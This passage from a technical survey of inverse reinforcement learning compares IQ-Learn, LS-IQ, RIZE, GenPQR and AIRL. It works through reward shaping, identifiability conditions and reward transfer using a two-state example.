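| Ant | 2,299 | 1,438 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 381 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

On six Atari games with 20 demonstrations each, IQ-Learn came close to the expert's score on most and beat it on Qbert, with 12,940 points against 11,496. Its weakest result was on BeamRider, where it scored 3,025 against the expert's 4,295. GAIL and ValueDICE were still near random play after a million steps.

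These results made IQ-Learn a standard baseline, but other researchers have had trouble reproducing its humanoid score. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, also with one demonstration, IQ-Learn reached only about a third of the expert's return. In *RIZE*, Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025) ran the official code with three and with ten demonstrations, and it did not reach expert level on the humanoid in either case. The method seems to depend heavily on its settings. For complex tasks, Garg and colleagues used a policy learning rate one-tenth of the soft actor-critic default.

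### The learned reward as a density ratio

The game also determines what the reward measures. Hold the policy fixed and consider the reward for one state-action pair. It contributes ρ_E·φ(r) − ρ·r to the objective, where ρ_E is how often the expert visits the pair and ρ is how often the learner does, both discounted. Setting the derivative to zero gives

φ'(r) = ρ/ρ_E

The optimal reward is therefore a function only of the ratio of the learner's visits to the expert's. The choice of φ determines that function and the divergence that the policy minimises.

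| Divergence | φ(x) | Reward | Reward where ρ = ρ_E |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ² (α = 1) | x − x²/4 | 2(1 − ρ/ρ_E) | 0 |
| Forward KL | 1 + log x | ρ_E/ρ | 1 |
| Reverse KL | −exp(−x − 1) | log(ρ_E/ρ) − 1 | −1 |
| Squared Hellinger | x/(1 + x) | √(ρ_E/ρ) − 1 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(2 − exp(−x)) | log(½ + ½ρ_E/ρ) | 0 |

Each of these rewards is high where the learner goes too rarely and low where it goes too often. This helps correct the learner, but it is an odd description of what the expert wants. If the learner matched the expert perfectly, the reward would be the same everywhere, and under a constant reward the soft-optimal policy in the two-state example chooses each action with equal probability. The learner therefore has to stop short of a perfect match, and the reward comes from the remaining mismatch.

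In the two-state example with α = 1, the trained learner chooses R with probability about 0.59, compared with the expert's 0.622. The rewards for L and R are −0.26 and 0.03 in state A, and −0.12 and 0.17 in state B. Increasing α weakens the penalty and shrinks the mismatch between learner and expert, but the formula r = 2α(1 − ρ/ρ_E) multiplies that mismatch by the larger α, so the rewards approach a finite limit.

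Visit counts depend on which states actions lead to, so these rewards do too. Garg and colleagues list this as a limitation because it keeps the reward from transferring easily to other environments.

### One policy, many implicit rewards

A Q-function can reproduce the expert perfectly and still imply almost any reward in the shaping family. The simplest case is Q = log π. The exponentials of Q then sum to one over the actions in every state, so V is zero and the implied reward is log π. Adding each state's true soft value to this Q gives a Q-function that implies the true reward. Both Q-functions have the same policy and likelihood, so only the penalty can distinguish them.

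As the χ² penalty gets weaker, IQ-Learn approaches the reward with the smallest expected square on the expert's data, among all rewards that explain the expert exactly. To find it in the example, write V(A) = a and V(B) = b. The candidates are

r(A,L) = −0.974 + 0.5a
r(A,R) = −0.474 + a − 0.5b
r(B,L) = −0.974 + b − 0.5a
r(B,R) = −0.474 + 0.5b

The expert's discounted visits to these pairs are 0.331, 0.546, 0.424 and 0.699. Minimising the weighted sum of squares gives a = 1.229 and b = 1.422. The last column shows the result of swapping the effects of L and R and then retraining an agent on each reward.

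| Reward | A, L | A, R | B, L | B, R | Expected square | Visits to B after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.122 | 1.122 |
| Log π | −0.974 | −0.474 | −0.974 | −0.474 | 0.996 | 0.878 |
| IQ-Learn, weak penalty | −0.36 | 0.04 | −0.17 | 0.24 | 0.095 | 0.924 |

The true reward ignores the action, but IQ-Learn's reward is 0.40 higher for R than for L in both states. More demonstrations would not remove this difference, because the calculation already uses the expert's exact visit frequencies. Subtracting a constant from the true reward doesn't help either, because the resulting state-only reward, −0.5 in A and 0.5 in B, has an expected square of 0.5, more than five times that of IQ-Learn's reward.

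The explicit learner with one parameter per state-action pair learned almost the same values (−0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.3), so the reward's dependence on the action does not come from learning it implicitly. But the dependence is harder to remove with a Q-function, which cannot simply drop the action from its inputs. Garg and colleagues therefore have to change the objective to get state-only rewards.

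The result after the swap also depends on how one stores the reward. The 0.924 in the table comes from computing r(s,a) in the original environment and keeping those four numbers. Suppose instead that the agent computes Q(s,a) − γV(s') during retraining, using the next states it actually reaches. Since Q(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s), each reading equals

log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s')

The value terms are now a proper shaping term for the new environment and have no effect on the policy. The remaining term, log π, has π as its soft-optimal policy under any dynamics. An agent retrained from scratch therefore gets the same result as the clone, 0.878 visits to B. This holds for any Q-function whose V is the log-sum-exp of Q, even one that implied the true reward in the original environment.

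### Changing the penalty

Other methods learn a Q-function from demonstrations but control its implied reward differently. ValueDICE, by Kostrikov and colleagues (2020), minimises the reverse KL divergence, so its reward is the log of ρ_E/ρ. Garg and colleagues trace two of its problems to the form of the divergence it uses, which gives biased gradient estimates from samples, and to its adversarial policy updates. They propose φ(x) = −exp(−x), which gives the same reward without the biased gradients.

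SQIL (Reddy et al., 2020) runs soft Q-learning with a fixed reward of 1 for every expert transition and 0 for every learner transition, instead of searching for a reward. When the learner takes the expert's action in the same state, that state-action pair receives both rewards. Garg et al. argue that, as a result, the solution depends on the sampling and training can become unstable near convergence.

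LS-IQ explains why such fixed labels work as well as they do. Al-Hafez and colleagues start from a gap between IQ-Learn's theory and its code. The derivation penalises rewards only on expert data. Where the learner goes but the expert never does, ρ_E is zero, and nothing stops the reward from falling without limit. For continuous control, IQ-Learn's code therefore penalises squared rewards on an equal mixture of expert and learner data. With this penalty, scaled by a constant c, the optimal reward is

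r(s,a) = (1/c) · (ρ_E − ρ)/(ρ_E + ρ)

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. Completing the square also turns the objective into a regression. On expert data, the implied reward should be close to 1/c, and on the learner's data close to −1/c. This is reinforcement learning with two fixed rewards, much like SQIL with −1 in place of 0.

With the mixture, half of the penalty depends on where the learner goes, so π_Q no longer solves the inner problem exactly. The original work on IQ-Learn did not address this problem. Al-Hafez and colleagues derive the correct policy by training an additional network to predict future squared rewards. The correction made little difference in their experiments, so the inconsistency seems to matter more in theory than in practice.

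#### Absorbing states

How a method handles the end of an episode matters much more. In many simulated robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, and formally the agent then stays in an absorbing state forever. IQ-Learn's code gives this state a value of zero. If the other rewards are mostly positive, ending the episode is worse than continuing, so the agent learns to survive even when it should not (survival bias). If they are mostly negative, the agent has an incentive to end the episode early (termination bias).

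LS-IQ instead calculates the value of receiving the fixed reward forever, which is (1/c)/(1−γ) on expert data and the negative of this on the learner's data. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, falling has a value of −100 rather than 0. Al-Hafez and colleagues tested this on a point mass that has to reach a goal without entering a region that ends the episode. The agent reached the goal consistently with their rule but not with IQ-Learn's. They suspect the same cause for the poor results of a version of IQ-Learn on the Hopper, Walker2d and Atlas robots, where falls are common.

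The change that most improved LS-IQ's imitation works against recovering the reward. The full method regresses all the expert's Q-values towards the largest possible value, (1/c)/(1−γ), instead of towards reward plus discounted next value. Al-Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that this is not equivalent to the original problem and justify it only intuitively. If training reached this target, the implied reward would be 1/c at every step of every demonstration, so it could not distinguish the expert's goal from the path to it.

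#### Adaptive targets

Karimi and Ebadzadeh object that fixed targets treat all tasks alike. Their method, RIZE, replaces the targets 1/c and −1/c with two learned numbers, λ_E for expert data and λ_π for the learner's data. Each number follows the average implied reward on its data. RIZE also learns a distribution over returns and uses the mean as the Q-value.

In tests on four simulated robots, RIZE was the only method to reach expert level on the humanoid, and it did so with three demonstrations. IQ-Learn was its only close competitor on the other tasks. This evidence is limited because the tests used five random seeds, one of the main comparisons plots only the top quarter of episode returns, and the error bars show half a standard deviation.

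The theory also has a gap. Karimi and Ebadzadeh state that the implied reward converges to a weighted average of λ_E and λ_π, which would keep it bounded. Their proof minimises the penalty alone. Maximising the full objective adds another term,

(1/2c) · (ρ_E − ρ)/(ρ_E + ρ)

which can be as large as 5 with the c = 0.1 that they use on most tasks. The targets then follow the rewards that they are supposed to restrain. Adding the same constant to the reward and both targets leaves the objective unchanged, so nothing fixes the overall level. This may be why λ_π destabilised training unless it changed very slowly.

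### The log-policy as a reward

When many rewards fit the expert equally well, one option is to use the simplest, log π. It can be estimated with an ordinary classifier that predicts the expert's action from the state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) calls log π a "pseudo-reward" and examines which conclusions it supports.

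The reward log π can be used to compare policies as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. It differs from the true reward only by shaping, so the difference between two policies' returns is the same under both rewards. In the two-state example, a policy that always chooses R has an expected return of 1.500 under the true reward, compared with the expert's 1.122. Under log π, the returns are −0.948 and −1.326. The difference is 0.378 in both cases.

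This is enough to estimate, for example, how much a user would lose if a platform removed an option. The estimate doesn't require knowing the user's reward, as long as the removal doesn't change what the remaining options lead to. Van der Laan and colleagues also derive confidence intervals for such estimates, which flexible IRL methods generally lack.

The comparison fails when the dynamics change. After the swap in the example, always choosing L leads to B and has a true return 1 higher than always choosing R. Under log π, its return is 1 lower, so the difference has the wrong sign.

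To go from log π to a particular reward, one has to add an assumption. Economists who study the same model of behaviour, under the name dynamic discrete choice, often assume that one action has a known reward. In a classic model of when to replace a bus engine, for example, one option has a reward of zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises this to any assumption that fixes the average reward in each state, Σ_a μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s), for a chosen reference policy μ and a known function g. The method, GenPQR, has three steps:

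1. Estimate log π with a classifier.
2. Compute the ordinary Q-function of the policy μ, without entropy, for the reward log π − g.
3. Subtract from this Q-function its average under μ in each state, and add g.

The result is the only reward that satisfies the assumption and explains the expert. An earlier method, DeepPQR, learns part of its solution only from transitions that involve the reference action. In simulations with 200 trajectories and a rarely used reference action, the mean squared reward error was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a more common reference action, the errors were 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. The simulated rewards satisfied the assumption by design.

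A wrong assumption still gives a unique reward, but the wrong one. Suppose an analyst assumes that L always has a reward of 0 in the two-state example. In step 2, always choosing L has a value of −1.948 in both states, and R has a Q-value 0.5 higher than L. The recovered reward is then 0 for L and 0.5 for R in both states, which explains the expert's behavior perfectly but is not the expert's true reward. If the analyst instead knows that L has a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B, the same three steps recover the true reward exactly.

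## When a reward on states alone can be identified

Rewards that explain the same expert differ only by shaping, so every reward that explains the expert's policy π has the form

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

for some function v of the state, which is then the soft value. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that each choice of v gives exactly one such reward. A simple count explains the result. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown numbers. The policy supplies only n(k−1), because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves n free numbers, one value for each state.

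In the two-state example, only the difference d = v(B) − v(A) matters. The expert's log-odds of choosing R over L are 0.5 whatever d is, so demonstrations give no information about d. If we swap the effects of L and R and train a new agent with the same four reward numbers, the reward itself favours R by 0.5 − 0.5d, and the value of reaching B favours L by 0.5d. The agent's log-odds of moving to B are then d − 0.5.

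| Reward | d | Reward for R minus reward for L | Chance of moving to B after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | 0.622 |
| Smallest-norm (IQ-Learn, weak penalty) | 0.193 | 0.40 | 0.424 |
| Log π | 0 | 0.50 | 0.378 |

An agent that pressed buttons at random would move to B half the time, so both implicit rewards do worse than no reward. A reward with d = −3 does even worse. It explains the original expert perfectly, but the retrained agent moves to B only 3% of the time.

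A state-only reward must be the same for L and R, so 0.5 − 0.5d must be zero. This gives d = 1, and the only rewards left are the true one and copies of it shifted by a constant.

### Disentangled rewards

Fu and colleagues generalise this result to disentangled rewards, which have the same optimal policy as the true reward r under every dynamics in a given set.

Their main theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the state. Suppose a learner finds a state-only reward r'(s) that explains the expert in one environment, and that this environment meets a condition called decomposability. Then r' equals the true reward plus a constant, so it is disentangled with respect to all dynamics. The proof has four steps:

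1. Two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy differ by shaping, so r'(s) − r(s) = γE[f(s')|s,a] − f(s) for some function f.
2. The left side does not involve the action, so E[f(s')|s,a] must be the same for every action available in s.
3. If each action leads to one definite next state, f must take the same value at all the states that s can lead to in one step.
4. If chains of such equalities connect all the states, f is a constant c, and r'(s) = r(s) − (1−γ)c.

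The added constant is harmless unless episodes can end early, in which case it can cause survival or termination bias.

Fu and colleagues also prove a converse: a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only. Their proof swaps the actions in a small task, but a shorter argument works for rewards of the form r'(s,a). Under dynamics where actions don't affect the next state, an agent with a state-only true reward is indifferent between its actions. If r' differed between two actions, an agent trained on it would prefer one to the other, so r' would not be disentangled.

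The converse as stated is too strong because it also covers rewards that depend on the next state. For example, the reward r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) is not state-only, but Gleave and Toyer prove that such shaping preserves the soft-optimal policy under all dynamics.

### Linked states

Step 4 works when the environment is decomposable. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to both in one step. They also count u and w as linked if u is linked to v and v is linked to w. An environment is decomposable if every pair of states is linked. The two-state example is decomposable because A can lead to both A and B.

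The condition fails when states alternate between two layers. Suppose an agent at a junction J can move to room A or room B, and from either room can only return to J. The rooms are linked through J, but no state can lead to both J and a room. Let the true reward be 1 in A and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.5. A learner could instead infer a reward of 3 at J, 1 in A and 0 in B. This reward also depends only on the state, and it explains the expert's actions exactly, because an agent is at J every other step whatever it does. The extra 3 is a shaping term with f(J) = −4 and f(A) = f(B) = −2.

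Suppose the agent can now also stay where it is. An agent that maximises the true return goes to A and stays there, for a return of 2 from A onwards. Under the proposed reward, waiting at J is worth 6, so the agent never settles in A. The proposed reward fails to transfer because it contains shaping, even though it depends only on the state.

If the expert could have stayed put during the demonstrations, its preference for waiting in A would have ruled this reward out. Gleave and Toyer point out that adding a "stay" action to a grid similarly links all its cells. Without it, every move goes to an adjacent cell, which has the opposite colour if the grid is coloured like a checkerboard, so white cells are never linked to black ones.

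The condition is harder to check in a realistic task. Fu and colleagues say that all the environments in their experiments satisfy it. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard benchmarks such as the MuJoCo and Atari tasks satisfy it.

### Random transitions

Fu and colleagues state their theorem for any decomposable dynamics, but step 3 requires deterministic dynamics. When transitions are random, step 2 only equates averages of f. Suppose that both buttons in the two-state example lead to A or B with equal probability. The states are linked, but the choice of button has no effect, so the expert presses the buttons at random under every state-only reward, and the demonstrations contain no information about the reward.

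Gleave and Toyer therefore prove the result only for deterministic dynamics. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* lists four requirements for recovering the reward with Fu and colleagues' adversarial method: state-only structure, deterministic dynamics, linked states, and training that reaches an exact optimum.

Cao and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition that also covers random transitions. The only functions f whose expected next value is the same for every action, in every state, must be the constants. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write an equivalent condition with matrices. Let T_a be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a. Subtract each of the other actions' matrices from that of the first action, and stack the differences. The stack must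 have rank |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states:

rank [T₁ − T₂; T₁ − T₃; …] = |S| − 1

When the dynamics are deterministic, each nonzero row of the stack compares two states that share a predecessor, and the rank reaches |S| − 1 exactly when such links connect all the states. Decomposability is therefore a special case of the rank condition. If the buttons in the example do nothing, the stack is all zeros and the condition fails, as expected.

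*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also points out that decomposable environments can fail to determine the reward. It proposes a different test, rank(P − I) = |S| − 1, where P contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another and I is the identity matrix. This test is easy to pass and cannot be sufficient, because the junction task passes it under every policy even though many state-only rewards explain the expert's behavior there. Identifying the reward requires comparing the effects of different actions, which a single matrix P does not allow.

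*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats an unknown transition matrix as random, and shows that its condition for transfer then holds with high probability. This is some reassurance about arbitrary environments, but less about real ones, which can have regular structure that a random matrix almost never has. For example, a designer can easily build a grid on which every move changes colour without intending to.

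### Experts in several environments

Assuming that the reward depends only on the state can remove the ambiguity. Observing an expert with the same reward under different dynamics can also remove it, without that assumption. In the two-state example, an expert observed after the swap moves to B with probability 0.622. Only d = 1 gives this probability, so the two sets of demonstrations together determine the reward up to a constant.

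Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough if they differ sufficiently, but they state this condition in a form that is hard to check. Rolland and colleagues turn it into a rank condition on a matrix with one row of blocks, [I − γ₁T¹_a, I − γ₂T²_a], for each action a, where the superscripts refer to the two environments. The data determine the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, which means that constants are the only shaping terms the two environments share.

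The experts can even share an environment if they have different discount factors. The environment must then meet the same rank condition as it would for a single expert with a state-only reward. Adding a second expert with a different discount factor thus provides the same information as assuming that the reward does not depend on actions.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an experimenter who can freely choose the environments needs only a small number of them to remove all the ambiguity that experiments can remove. If the choice is restricted, a simple greedy algorithm extracts close to the most information possible from a given number of environments.

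Rolland and colleagues prove that in tasks with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, some ambiguity about the reward remains however many experts are observed. Adding any function of the weather to the reward leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged in every environment where the agent cannot influence the weather. This ambiguity also applies to state-only rewards, since a function of the weather is a function of the state. It matters for transfer only if the new environment gives the agent some control over the weather.

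### Nearly optimal is not enough

All these conditions assume that the learner knows the expert policies exactly. In practice it has only finitely many demonstrations, so it can only find a reward under which the experts are approximately optimal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that such a reward can fail badly under other dynamics. The paper calls a reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, for all dynamics in the set, an agent trained on it comes within ε of the best possible objective under the true reward.

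Their counterexample has two states, 0 and 1, and a true reward of 1 in state 1. In one expert's environment, actions have no effect, and the next state is 0 with probability 0.75. In the other's, the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount β. The rank condition for two experts holds for any β above zero. If the learner recovers the negative of the true reward, the first expert is exactly optimal for it, and the second falls short by an amount that shrinks with β. But in a third environment, an agent trained on this reward falls about 4.81 short of the best objective value, on a scale where no policy can have a return above 10.

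Both the true reward and the recovered one depend only on the state, so restricting the learner to state-only rewards would not have prevented the mistake.

The two-state example shows how little evidence an expert's actions can give about a reward, even when the reward is identifiable. Suppose R leads to B with probability 0.51 and L leads there with probability 0.49. The rank condition for state-only rewards holds, and a perfectly known policy would determine the reward. But the expert now chooses R with probability 0.5025, and the learner needs about 40,000 observed actions to distinguish this from 0.5 by even one standard error. With fewer, the learner could easily conclude that the expert prefers A.

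Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank condition with principal angles, which measure how far apart two linear subspaces are, in this case the sets of shaping terms for the two environments. If an angle is small, some change to the reward is almost pure shaping in both environments, so it is almost impossible to detect from the demonstrations. They prove that a reward transfers to any dynamics, within a chosen ε, if the experts' environments differ enough by this measure and every expert is close enough to optimal under the reward. Their algorithm finds a reward under which all K experts are within ε̂ of optimal, with high probability, after a number of steps proportional to K²/ε̂².

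### Small changes and continuous spaces

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour can guarantee that a learned reward transfers to slightly different dynamics, even with a single expert and no restriction on the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) seems to contradict this by showing that, for the standard models of expert behaviour, a reward learned under one set of dynamics may rank policies in the opposite order under another, however similar the two sets are.

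Their example is a slippery grid. In training, an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward pays 1 for each of these three moves and −1 for each of their mirror images to the left. Another pays −1 for moving straight right, 2 for each rightward diagonal, and the negatives of these for the leftward moves. Both pay nothing for moving straight up or down. Each action has the same expected reward under both, so no expert's behavior on the slippery grid could reveal which reward it has. On a grid without slipping, the agent moves only straight, so the first reward favors going right and the second favors going left.

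The results are compatible because they concern different classes of rewards. Skalse and Abate allow rewards of any size and rewards that depend on the next state, while Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider a bounded set of rewards on states and actions. The size of the reward matters even in the two-state example. If each button leads to the wrong state with probability 0.01, the retrained agent's log-odds of choosing R are 0.5 − 0.01d. With the true d = 1 they are 0.49, and with log π they are 0.50, so the error is negligible. With d = 100 they are −0.5, and the agent chooses the wrong button most of the time.

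Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for changes in the discount factor. Shaping terms cancel only under the discount factor that produced them, so under a different one they leave a remainder that can outweigh the real reward. A state-only reward that is correct up to a constant avoids both problems, but the learner must know the expert's discount factor to find it. In the example, a learner that assumed 0.9 instead of 0.5 would put B's reward only 0.556 above A's.

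Most of this theory covers finite numbers of states and actions, but robots have continuous ones. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the basic result to general state and action spaces, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Shaping is again the only ambiguity, apart from changes to the reward at states and actions that occur with probability zero. This result applies before the reward is restricted to states. Whether that restriction removes the ambiguity still depends on what the robot's actions can do.

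The 2026 paper makes that question easier to test for a reward that is a weighted sum of features. The weight changes that cannot be detected from demonstrations are exactly the directions in which the IRL loss is flat, and these directions are the same whatever the weights are. A practitioner could therefore choose a set of state features, compute the curvature of the loss, and look for flat directions other than those that only add a constant to the reward. The curvature for a feature reflects how much the choice of action changes the feature's expected future total. If the curvature is small but not zero, the weight can be identified in principle, but estimating it well takes many demonstrations.

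### When the true reward depends on actions

Many experts care about their actions. Drivers, for example, dislike braking hard. Skalse and Abate note that restricting rewards to a class helps only if the true reward is in that class and the learner always returns a reward from it.

The harm from wrongly restricting the reward to states depends on the size of the omitted action penalty. Suppose that pressing R reduces the expert's reward by 0.2 in the two-state example. The expert's log-odds of choosing R drop from 0.5 to 0.3, and a state-only learner fits this exactly by setting B's reward 0.6 above A's instead of 1. After the swap, an agent with the true reward moves to B with probability 0.668, since it no longer has to press R to get there. The probability is 0.574 with the learned reward and 0.426 with log π as the reward. The state-only reward is therefore wrong but still useful, because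 it leads the agent to favor B, as the true reward does.

With a penalty of 0.7 for pressing R, the expert avoids R more often than not, so the learner assigns B a lower reward than A. After the swap, this reward sends the agent to B with probability 0.450, but the correct probability is 0.769. Using log π as the reward gives 0.550, which is closer, because the expert avoided R due to the penalty for pressing it.

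Demonstrations can sometimes reveal the error. A and B offer the same exits, so any state-only reward predicts the same choice probabilities in both. If pressing R carried a penalty only in A, the expert would choose R less often in A than in B, and no state-only reward could fit those choices. A state-only reward has n unknowns and the policy has n(k−1) independent numbers, so the state-only assumption becomes easier to refute as the number of actions grows. A penalty that applies equally in every state, as in the calculation above, can still go unnoticed.

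Including the last action in the state lets a state-only reward penalize that action, but in the example it also brings back the earlier ambiguity. An agent in B has always just pressed R, so the learner cannot separate the reward for being in B from the reward for pressing R. After the swap, the agent arrives in B having pressed L, a combination that never occurred in training.

Demonstrations from a second environment are a better solution, because the results of Rolland and colleagues apply to rewards on states and actions. If pressing R carries a penalty of 0.2, the expert's log-odds of moving to B are 0.3 before the swap and 0.7 after it. Their average, 0.5, is the discounted advantage of reaching B, and half their difference, 0.2, is the penalty.

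When the experts' environments are too similar for this, Rolland and colleagues suggest restricting the reward to a weighted sum of chosen features. These could include features of the state and a few of the action, such as the force it uses. Using fewer features makes the weights easier to determine, but leaving out a penalty will distort the other weights, just as the penalty for pressing R distorted the value of B.

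## Splitting a discriminator into reward and shaping

Even when demonstrations determine a state-only reward, a learner needs a practical way to find it. On a simulated robot, solving the soft Bellman equations after every change to the reward takes too much computation. Adversarial imitation avoids this by training a discriminator alongside the policy. Fu and colleagues built a reward function into the discriminator, so that training the discriminator also learns a reward.

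### What GAIL's discriminator leaves behind

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the method of Ho and Ermon, trains a discriminator D(s,a) to estimate the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert rather than the learner. (Their paper labels the two classes the other way round.) The policy tries to make the two indistinguishable:

min over π, max over D:  E_expert[log D] + E_π[log(1 − D)] − λH(π)

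Each iteration collects trajectories with the current policy, takes one gradient step on D, and then improves the policy with −log(1 − D) as its reward. Ho and Ermon improve the policy using trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy.

For a fixed policy, each pair contributes ρ_E log D + ρ log(1 − D) to the objective, where ρ_E and ρ are the expert's and the learner's discounted visits. The best discriminator is therefore D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ), and *Learning Sparse Rewarded Tasks from Sub-Optimal Demonstrations* (2020) gives the same formula. The policy's reward becomes log(1 + ρ_E/ρ), which is log 2 more than the Jensen–Shannon reward in the table of IQ-Learn's penalties.

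In the two-state example, suppose the learner starts by pressing the buttons at random. The best discriminator outputs 0.40 for L and 0.52 for R in state A, and 0.46 and 0.58 in state B. These outputs steer the learner towards B. Once the learner matches the expert, however, D is 1/2 for every state-action pair and the reward is log 2 everywhere. A new agent trained on that final discriminator would press the buttons at random.

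Ho and Ermon describe the discriminator as a local cost function that gives the current policy a direction to move in. This was enough for imitation. On most of their physics-based tasks, GAIL reached at least 70% of the expert's performance with every amount of data they tried. On the humanoid it matched the expert exactly, while behavioural cloning never got past 60%. They set the entropy weight λ to zero in all tasks but one, so in theory the learner matches the expert perfectly, leaving no mismatch from which to read a reward. Real training stops somewhat short of this, and the discriminator then contains the last learner's mistakes, which are a poor guide for a different learner.

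### A discriminator that contains the policy

Fu and colleagues give the discriminator a fixed structure:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

The learner knows its own policy, so it can insert π(a|s) and train only f. The discriminator's structure comes from GAN-GCL, which Finn and colleagues proposed in 2016 for classifying whole trajectories. Fu and colleagues found that using whole trajectories made training too noisy, so they classified single steps instead.

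The policy's reward is now log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). Its sum over a run is the return under f plus the policy's entropy, so the policy step is ordinary maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with f as the reward.

When the learner matches the expert and D is 1/2 everywhere, exp f must equal the expert's policy. GAIL's discriminator contains no information about the expert at this point, but this one ends with f = log π, which equals Q(s,a) − V(s), the advantage of the action. However, log π is the reward that fails after a change in dynamics. Fu and colleagues call the advantage a heavily entangled reward because it scores each action by what was optimal in the training environment.

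### Why f cannot depend on the state alone

An explicit learner gets a state-only reward by dropping the action from the reward's inputs, but this doesn't work for f. When the policy matches the expert perfectly, f must equal log π(a|s), which differs between actions unless the expert chooses uniformly at random. In state A of the example, exp f(A) would have to equal both 0.378 and 0.622, the probabilities of the two actions.

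The failure affects the policy as well. An agent trained on a state-only f with f(B) − f(A) = 1 would behave like the expert, but discriminator training would not preserve this f. Once the learner matches the expert, the best-fitting f has the same value in both states, and the learner drifts back towards random button presses. The two updates balance when the learner presses R about 52.5% of the time, compared with the expert's 62.2%. At that point f(B) − f(A) is about 0.20 instead of 1.

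### Reward plus shaping

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), Fu and colleagues' final method, splits f into two functions with separate parameters:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The function g is the reward, and h is a potential, so the last two terms are potential shaping. The action can affect f only through the next state, but f can still represent the advantage in a deterministic environment with a state-only reward, where the advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s) and has the same form. Ideally, h learns the value function and g learns the reward.

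In the two-state example, setting f equal to log π gives four equations:

A, L:  g(A) − 0.5h(A) = −0.974

A, R:  g(A) + 0.5h(B) − h(A) = −0.474

B, L:  g(B) + 0.5h(A) − h(B) = −0.974

B, R:  g(B) − 0.5h(B) = −0.474

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives h(B) − h(A) = 1. Subtracting the first from the fourth gives g(B) − g(A) = 0.5 + 0.5[h(B) − h(A)] = 1, which is the true difference in reward. The third equation follows from the other three, so one number remains free. Setting h(A) = 1.948 gives the true rewards, 0 and 1, and the true values. Setting h(A) = 0 instead gives rewards of −0.974 and 0.026, which produce the same behaviour.

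The restriction on g is essential. If g could also depend on the action, the same four equations would have six unknowns, and g = log π with h = 0 would solve them.

The general proof compares the two forms of the advantage. Let k(s) = V(s) − h(s). Setting g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) equal to r(s) + γV(s') − V(s) and rearranging gives

g(s) − r(s) + k(s) = γk(s')

The left side does not involve the next state, so k must be constant in a decomposable environment, by the same argument used for f in Fu and colleagues' main theorem. Therefore h(s) = V(s) − k and g(s) = r(s) − (1−γ)k, and the offset in either function determines the offset in the other. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* states this relation as adding C to the reward adds C/(1−γ) to the value.

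Since g is a reward function with its own parameters, AIRL counts as an explicit method here, even though it trains g through a classifier. GAIL and the version with an unrestricted f(s,a) are implicit.

### Training

AIRL repeats four steps:

1. Collect trajectories with the current policy.
2. Train g and h by logistic regression to tell the expert's transitions from the learner's.
3. Compute the reward f − log π for the learner's transitions.
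4. Improve the policy on this reward with any reinforcement-learning algorithm.

Step 2 is closely related to dual ascent. The gradient of the classification objective is

E_expert[(1 − D)∇f] − E_π[D∇f]

Suppose the policy is soft-optimal for the current g and h is the corresponding value function. In a deterministic environment, exp f then equals π, so D is 1/2 on every transition, whether or not the learner resembles the expert. The discriminator's gradient becomes half of E_expert[∇f] − E_π[∇f]. The shaping terms telescope to the same starting-state term in both expectations and cancel, which leaves half the dual-ascent gradient for g. AIRL does not train the policy and h to convergence between updates of g, so in practice this holds only approximately.

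Before training ends, the learned reward g is the true reward plus a correction for the current learner's mistakes. For any fixed policy, the best f is log π_E(a|s) + log[d_E(s)/d(s)], where π_E is the expert's policy and d_E(s) and d(s) are the expert's and the learner's discounted visits to the state. The second term is the correction, and it ends up in g because it depends only on the state. The table shows this in the two-state example, assuming that each round fits the discriminator perfectly and then solves for the best policy.

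| Round | Learner's probability of R | g(B) − g(A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.246 |
| 2 | 0.651 | 0.942 |
| 3 | 0.616 | 1.014 |
| Limit | 0.622 | 1 |

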